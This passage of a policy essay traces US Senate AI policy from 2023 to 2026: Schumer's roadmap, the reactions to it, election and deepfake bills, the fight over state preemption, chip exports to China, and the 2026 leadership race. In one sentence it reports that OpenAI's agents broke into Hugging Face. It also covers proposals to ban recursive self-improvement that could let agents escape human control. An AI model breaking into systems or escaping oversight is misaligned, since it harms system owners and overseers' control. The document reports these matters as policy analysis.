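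Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed much more regulation in September 2023. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would make developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To qualify, developers would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. People harmed by a model could sue its developer.

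A month before the roadmap appeared, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) sent the working group a narrower plan, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) covers future models that are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and are either general-purpose or intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work. Developers would have to notify a federal overseer before training such a model, build in safeguards against risks in those four areas, protect the model from theft and obtain a licence before releasing it. Riskier models would be available to fewer people.

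This plan also had a gap. It dealt with people misusing AI, but a system that its developers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when everyone using it means well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose chief executive had spoken at the eighth forum, pointed this out in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

The European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act in March 2024. The act bans social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, and sets transparency requirements for high-risk uses in employment and medical devices, as Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead* summarised it. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Senate working group asked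 committees only to consider banning social scoring.

Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was lighter than any of these. Governments, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and leading companies agreed to cooperate with government testing. Neither statement legally bound developers.

It is therefore fair to call the roadmap "light" compared with everything except Bletchley. The two Senate frameworks were also outlines with no legal force, but their sponsors had decided what developers should have to do. The working group neither recommended licensing nor explained why it had rejected the idea, although Casado had argued against it at the eighth forum.

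### The reception

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) quotes Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had opposed licences at the first forum, as saying the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". Richards of the Chamber of Commerce called the roadmap "a significant step forward for America's global technological leadership". Several of its recommendations matched the Chamber's own, including money for research, a review of gaps in existing law and more skilled immigration. However, the Chamber worried that the roadmap lacked an international strategy and did not address how the government would get enough AI expertise.

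Some praise came from outside industry. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called the roadmap an "important start", according to Digital Arizona News. Gastfriend (2024), head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, commended the roadmap's "constructive policy proposals".

Most civil society groups condemned the roadmap. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Miller and Hendrix that a year of closed meetings had produced a document "stripped of our shared values". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Counting words is a crude test, because the senators also wrote that AI should not violate anti-discrimination laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union gave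 a better example, noting that the senators wrote only that "some have concerns" about unequal effects, even though organisations had given the forums extensive evidence of discrimination.

Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Sam Altman and lobbyists had written it. That charge is too simple, since some companies at the first forum had favoured licences, but companies that wanted federal money without new duties had good reason to be satisfied. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who took part in the forums, found it telling that the roadmap's most vocal supporters were those who gained most from inaction.

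Within a week, thirteen organisations responded with a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Its contributors included AI Now, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They collected 206 sources under eleven headings, including racial justice, labour, privacy, competition and climate change, and called for enforceable law on each. They mainly criticised the senators for pledging $32 billion of public money without committing to any safeguards.

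The contributors overstated some of the roadmap's omissions. They wrote that it left out AI's effects on the environment entirely, but the senators had asked for data on data centres' energy use and for efforts to limit rising demand, though mostly to keep the country competitive and energy cheap. The contributors also declined to analyse the roadmap in depth, calling such analysis futile. They did not include catastrophic risk among their eleven headings.

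People who worried about catastrophe were divided over the roadmap. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) welcomed the roadmap's recognition of the risks from AGI but wanted regulation soon. The Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risk, criticized it more harshly, complaining in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought the senators had gone too far. He told Miller and Hendrix that the proposals on export controls and classified models were aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

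### The working group's defence

Schumer answered that committees write legislation and that only bipartisan bills could pass. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said that compromise was better than "getting nothing done". Young told reporters, "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness." Reggie Babin, Schumer's former chief counsel and by then a lobbyist with technology clients, told the Washington Post that the aim had been to satisfy the 80 per cent of stakeholders in the middle.

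Political obstacles are a good explanation for the absence of a comprehensive bill. Schumer needed Republican votes in the Senate and then a majority in the Republican House. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, had recently criticised the Biden administration for trying to regulate AI too closely. Committee chairs had also shown with the Endless Frontier Act that they could delay a leader's plan. Rumman Chowdhury, who had advised the working group and thought it neglected several harms, told Roll Call that the group probably could not have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

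It explains the vagueness about safety less well. Licensing had supporters in both parties, as the Blumenthal–Hawley and Romney frameworks showed. The frameworks' six sponsors were far short of 60 votes, but the working group could publish a roadmap without a vote. It could have listed licensing, mandatory testing and reporting as options, given the arguments for each, and let the committees choose.

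The senators cited bills by number to fund research and prizes, help small businesses buy software, collect data on jobs and study gaps in financial regulation, but they named none that would require developers to test powerful models. Some of this difference reflects what Republicans would accept, but it gave committees clear instructions on spending while leaving questions about safety open.

Schumer could still press the committees while leaving the drafting to them, as he had over the Endless Frontier Act by promising floor time. After the roadmap he met the chairs again and urged them to send AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. He hoped to pass some legislation by the end of the year, but he did not promise floor time for rules on powerful models in that statement or in his floor speech. The Future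 of Life Institute (2024), which Tegmark leads, feared that relying on committees would delay a law until too late to matter, and proposed licences and assessments before deployment. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology was glad that committees had begun work but found it "slow and diffuse". She thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help to pass the safeguards.

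## What became law and what Schumer did next, 2024 to 2026

Schumer remained majority leader for less than eight months after he published the roadmap. In that time Congress passed neither a broad AI law nor the emergency funding the working group had asked for. The most important AI bill from this period to become law deals with intimate deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. President Trump signed it after Schumer lost his majority.

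### The election bills

Schumer wanted the election bills to go first. On the day the roadmap appeared, the Senate Rules Committee, which Amy Klobuchar chaired, approved three of them. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements made substantially with AI. The third bill would have required a federal commission to write guidance for election officials.

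On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the first two by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected on free-speech grounds, which stopped both bills even though each had a Republican co-sponsor. His concern had some basis, since that October a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election content because it probably violated the First Amendment.

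After an objection, the majority leader can still move to take up a bill and then call a vote to end debate, which needs 60 senators and can use up several days of floor time. Schumer did not force such a vote on either bill, so nobody knows how many Republicans besides the co-sponsors would have supported them. Supporters reintroduced the ban in 2025, but neither bill had become law by December 2026.

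### Research computing and intimate deepfakes

The CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, should have been easier to pass. It places no duties on AI companies, and every member of the working group except Schumer had sponsored it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on the same day that Hagerty blocked the election bills, but it never reached a floor vote. A Democrat and a Republican reintroduced it in the House in 2025, and it does not appear to have become law since. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the resource since January 2024, so some researchers got computing power and data without the act. However, a pilot is easier to cut than a programme that Congress has authorised.

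The bills on intimate deepfakes did better. They passed the Senate by unanimous consent, the same procedure that had stopped the election bills. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who make or share these images. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to it in June 2024 because she thought it too broad, and the Senate passed an amended version six weeks later. The House did not take it up. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, after users of Musk's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, but it does not appear to have passed the House.

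The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored, became law. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a victim reports it. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it that May. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on such images, but Cruz, Klobuchar and the victims who campaigned for the bill deserve more of the credit than the working group does. The act regulates what people publish and what platforms host, and does not require anyone to test an AI model.

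### Why the other bills stalled

While he was still majority leader, Schumer gave a floor speech accusing Senate Republicans of walking away from negotiations on bipartisan AI legislation. Hickok and Rotenberg acknowledge the speech but argue that his closed forums contributed to the failure. Without public hearings, they write, neither the press nor the public understood much about the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

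Some evidence supports Schumer's account. A Republican blocked the election bills. In the House, Republican leaders opposed the main privacy bill, and the committee responsible for it cancelled a vote in June 2024. But his account of the negotiations is one side of a private conversation, and outsiders cannot check who walked away or over what. Republican resistance to regulation also does not explain why the CREATE AI Act did not become law, since it had Republican sponsors and would not have regulated anyone.

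The timing of public concern about AI weakens the case against the closed forums. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Pew had already measured 52 per cent in August 2023, before the first forum, so the public was worried throughout the time the bills stalled. The public also had information about the election bills, because a committee had debated and approved them in the open.

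Hickok and Rotenberg have a stronger argument if they mean that general worry accomplishes little until people know which bill to support and who opposes it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an example. Teenage victims told their stories in public, Melania Trump took up the cause, and few members of Congress wanted to vote against them. A transcript of the forums would not have created that kind of pressure for the election bills, but a recorded vote might have, because it would have shown voters who opposed the bills three months before an election. Republican opposition therefore better explains why the regulatory bills failed, but Schumer controlled the floor and chose not to make the opponents vote.

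### The fight over state laws

Congress passed little AI legislation, so states wrote most of the new rules, and in 2025 Republicans tried to stop them. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The bill would have preempted, or overridden, state law, but it included no federal rules to replace it. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

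The ban was in a budget reconciliation bill, which needed only a simple majority to pass, so Democrats could not block it with a filibuster. They needed Republicans to break with their leaders, and many did. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

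Schumer and Cruz both voted with the 99, so the vote is weak evidence of what either wanted. Nor does it show whether Schumer would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. That question came up again in September 2026, when the Republican majority leader, John Thune, negotiated with Cruz and Klobuchar over a bill on the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of the draft, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

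The power to block a release went well beyond the roadmap, and it came from Republican-led talks. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the main dispute became who would run the tests. Schumer was not one of the three senators leading the talks, although any deal would have needed Democratic votes.

Two days after that report, advocacy groups pressed him and Thune on the same points in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). ARI signed it alongside groups as different as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. Most of the organisations behind the 2024 shadow report had focused on discrimination, labour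 and privacy, but these signatories put catastrophic risk first and wrote that the most advanced systems posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity".

### DeepSeek and chip sales to China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American models at a reported fraction of the cost. Schumer told the Senate that people were calling this America's Sputnik moment in AI, after the Soviet satellite that drove the United States to spend heavily on science in the late 1950s. He said it proved he had been right to make AI a priority in the previous Congress. He had used this argument to seek research money since 2019, and he did not use it now to propose new regulation.

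DeepSeek's success also complicated the case for export controls. The company had trained the model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Opponents could argue that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters could answer that the rules had been too loose, since DeepSeek had bought the chips legally before the government tightened the rules.

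Schumer sided with the supporters. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Schumer and five other Democratic senators asked Trump to reverse the decision. They objected both to helping China's armed forces and to selling exceptions to a national security rule. That December Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share.

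This position was firmer than the roadmap's, which had mostly asked for more staff and further study. It was also easy for an opposition leader to take, because it meant criticising a president of the other party. However, chip controls are among the few measures that both Schumer and people worried about loss of control have favoured. Schumer wants them to keep the United States ahead of China, while Bourgon wanted them to stop anyone, including American companies, from building systems too dangerous to manage. The same rule can serve both purposes until American companies need restraining.

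### The September 2026 briefing request

In 2026 Schumer focused more on cyberattacks that use AI. On 7 May he wrote to Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, about the exposure of cities, counties and state agencies to these attacks, according to MEAWW's *Schumer urges faster DHS response as AI-driven hacking threats grow* (2026). He asked for a national plan by 1 July covering the next six to 12 months. He wanted it to explain, among other things, how the department would share information about emerging threats and help local governments patch vulnerable systems quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*.

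Events that summer made the subject more urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

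Schumer responded by asking the administration for a classified briefing for all senators. The regional news site FingerLakes1.com reported his questions in *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He asked how officials tested frontier models before deployment and assessed severe risks, since the administration had not published its framework for doing so. He also asked how it was keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids, water systems and election systems against AI-enabled attacks.

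These were good questions, and the one about testing returned to the requirement that Schumer had proposed in April 2023 and then dropped. He proposed no bill, but said that Congress might need to act if the administration did not. As minority leader he could not schedule a vote, but he could have endorsed legislation. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," had a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it that same week.

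A classified briefing would also have been closed to the public, the weakness critics had found in the forums. Secrecy is easier to defend when officials discuss cyber defences than when executives discuss what rules they would like. Still, senators could not have told voters what they learned, and the administration's framework for testing models would have stayed secret unless the administration chose to publish it.

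### The leadership contest

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Two days later Schumer said at an event in Washington that his priorities would include protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In the roadmap he had treated data centres' energy demand mainly as a matter of competitiveness, but voters had since made household bills the issue. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, 56 per cent said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

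Chris Van Hollen entered the race for majority leader on 12 November and made AI central to his campaign. A week later John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates that the Senate was acting too slowly and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, he asked for policies to support third-party evaluation of AI systems, reduce cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable. He also asked the candidates to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors without human direction.

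In his reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, stronger export controls and more scrutiny of how the industry finances itself (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995.

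The proposed ban shows how far the debate had moved since the roadmap, which did not discuss loss of control. Such a ban would be hard to write because AI already produces much of the code at leading laboratories. A statute would have to distinguish a model that helps engineers build its successor from one that directs the work itself, and neither senator said where to draw that line. Van Hollen's demand for independent evaluation was closer to ready for a vote because Hawley, Blumenthal and others had already drafted legislation on it.

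He also addressed the Senate procedures that had stopped the election bills. At a news conference on 19 November, he compared the Senate to a glacier and proposed changing its procedures so that powerful companies could not hold up bills indefinitely, Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. Schumer's 2023 process had worked around the committees but had not changed the rules for passing a bill.

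#### A committee for AI

Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Senate creates select committees for particular subjects, often for a limited time. Hickenlooper also suggested a select committee, with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers, which would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation.

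Either committee would have advantages over the Insight Forums. It could hold public hearings, keep a permanent expert staff and, if Congress gave it the power, compel executives to testify under oath. But jurisdiction would remain a problem. Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee would complement existing committees, which suggests that those committees would keep control of their subjects. Joint committees usually study issues and cannot send bills to the floor. Unless senators gave the new committee that power, it could produce another set of recommendations for the same committee chairs to take up or ignore.

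#### Schumer's pledge and his election

In response to Van Hollen's plan, a Schumer spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an ambitious AI agenda. The spokesperson said Senate Democrats were working on "comprehensive legislation" to address serious risks to national security, workers and consumers, "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation".

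Most of the statement repeats the security, accountability and innovation aims of the SAFE Innovation framework. It omits the framework's aims of explainability and defending democracy, although the election bills remain unfinished. It also does not mention testing, liability, preemption or loss of control, so it is less specific than Schumer's request for a briefing two months earlier.

Schumer's method had changed more than his aims. In 2023 he worked with two Republicans and one other Democrat, none of them the chair of a relevant committee, and after the roadmap he wanted bills to move one at a time. Now he promised comprehensive legislation and was preparing it with the Democrats who would run the committees. Involving them should reduce the risk that chairs resist a plan they did not write. But Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 seats at most, so a bill written only by Democrats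 would still need Republican votes to end debate.

Democrats reelected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen by secret ballot on 1 December. The result is weak evidence of which AI plan they preferred. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that the two men agreed on most issues and that Van Hollen had argued mainly for a new face. Schumer's allies credited him with the party's election victories, while some senators held back public support as they negotiated for committee seats. Peter Welch and Ed Markey revealed afterwards that they had voted for Van Hollen. Neither cited AI in the statements quoted in Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026).

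Schumer does not appear to have published an AI plan between the vote and 5 December, or said whether he supports a select committee.
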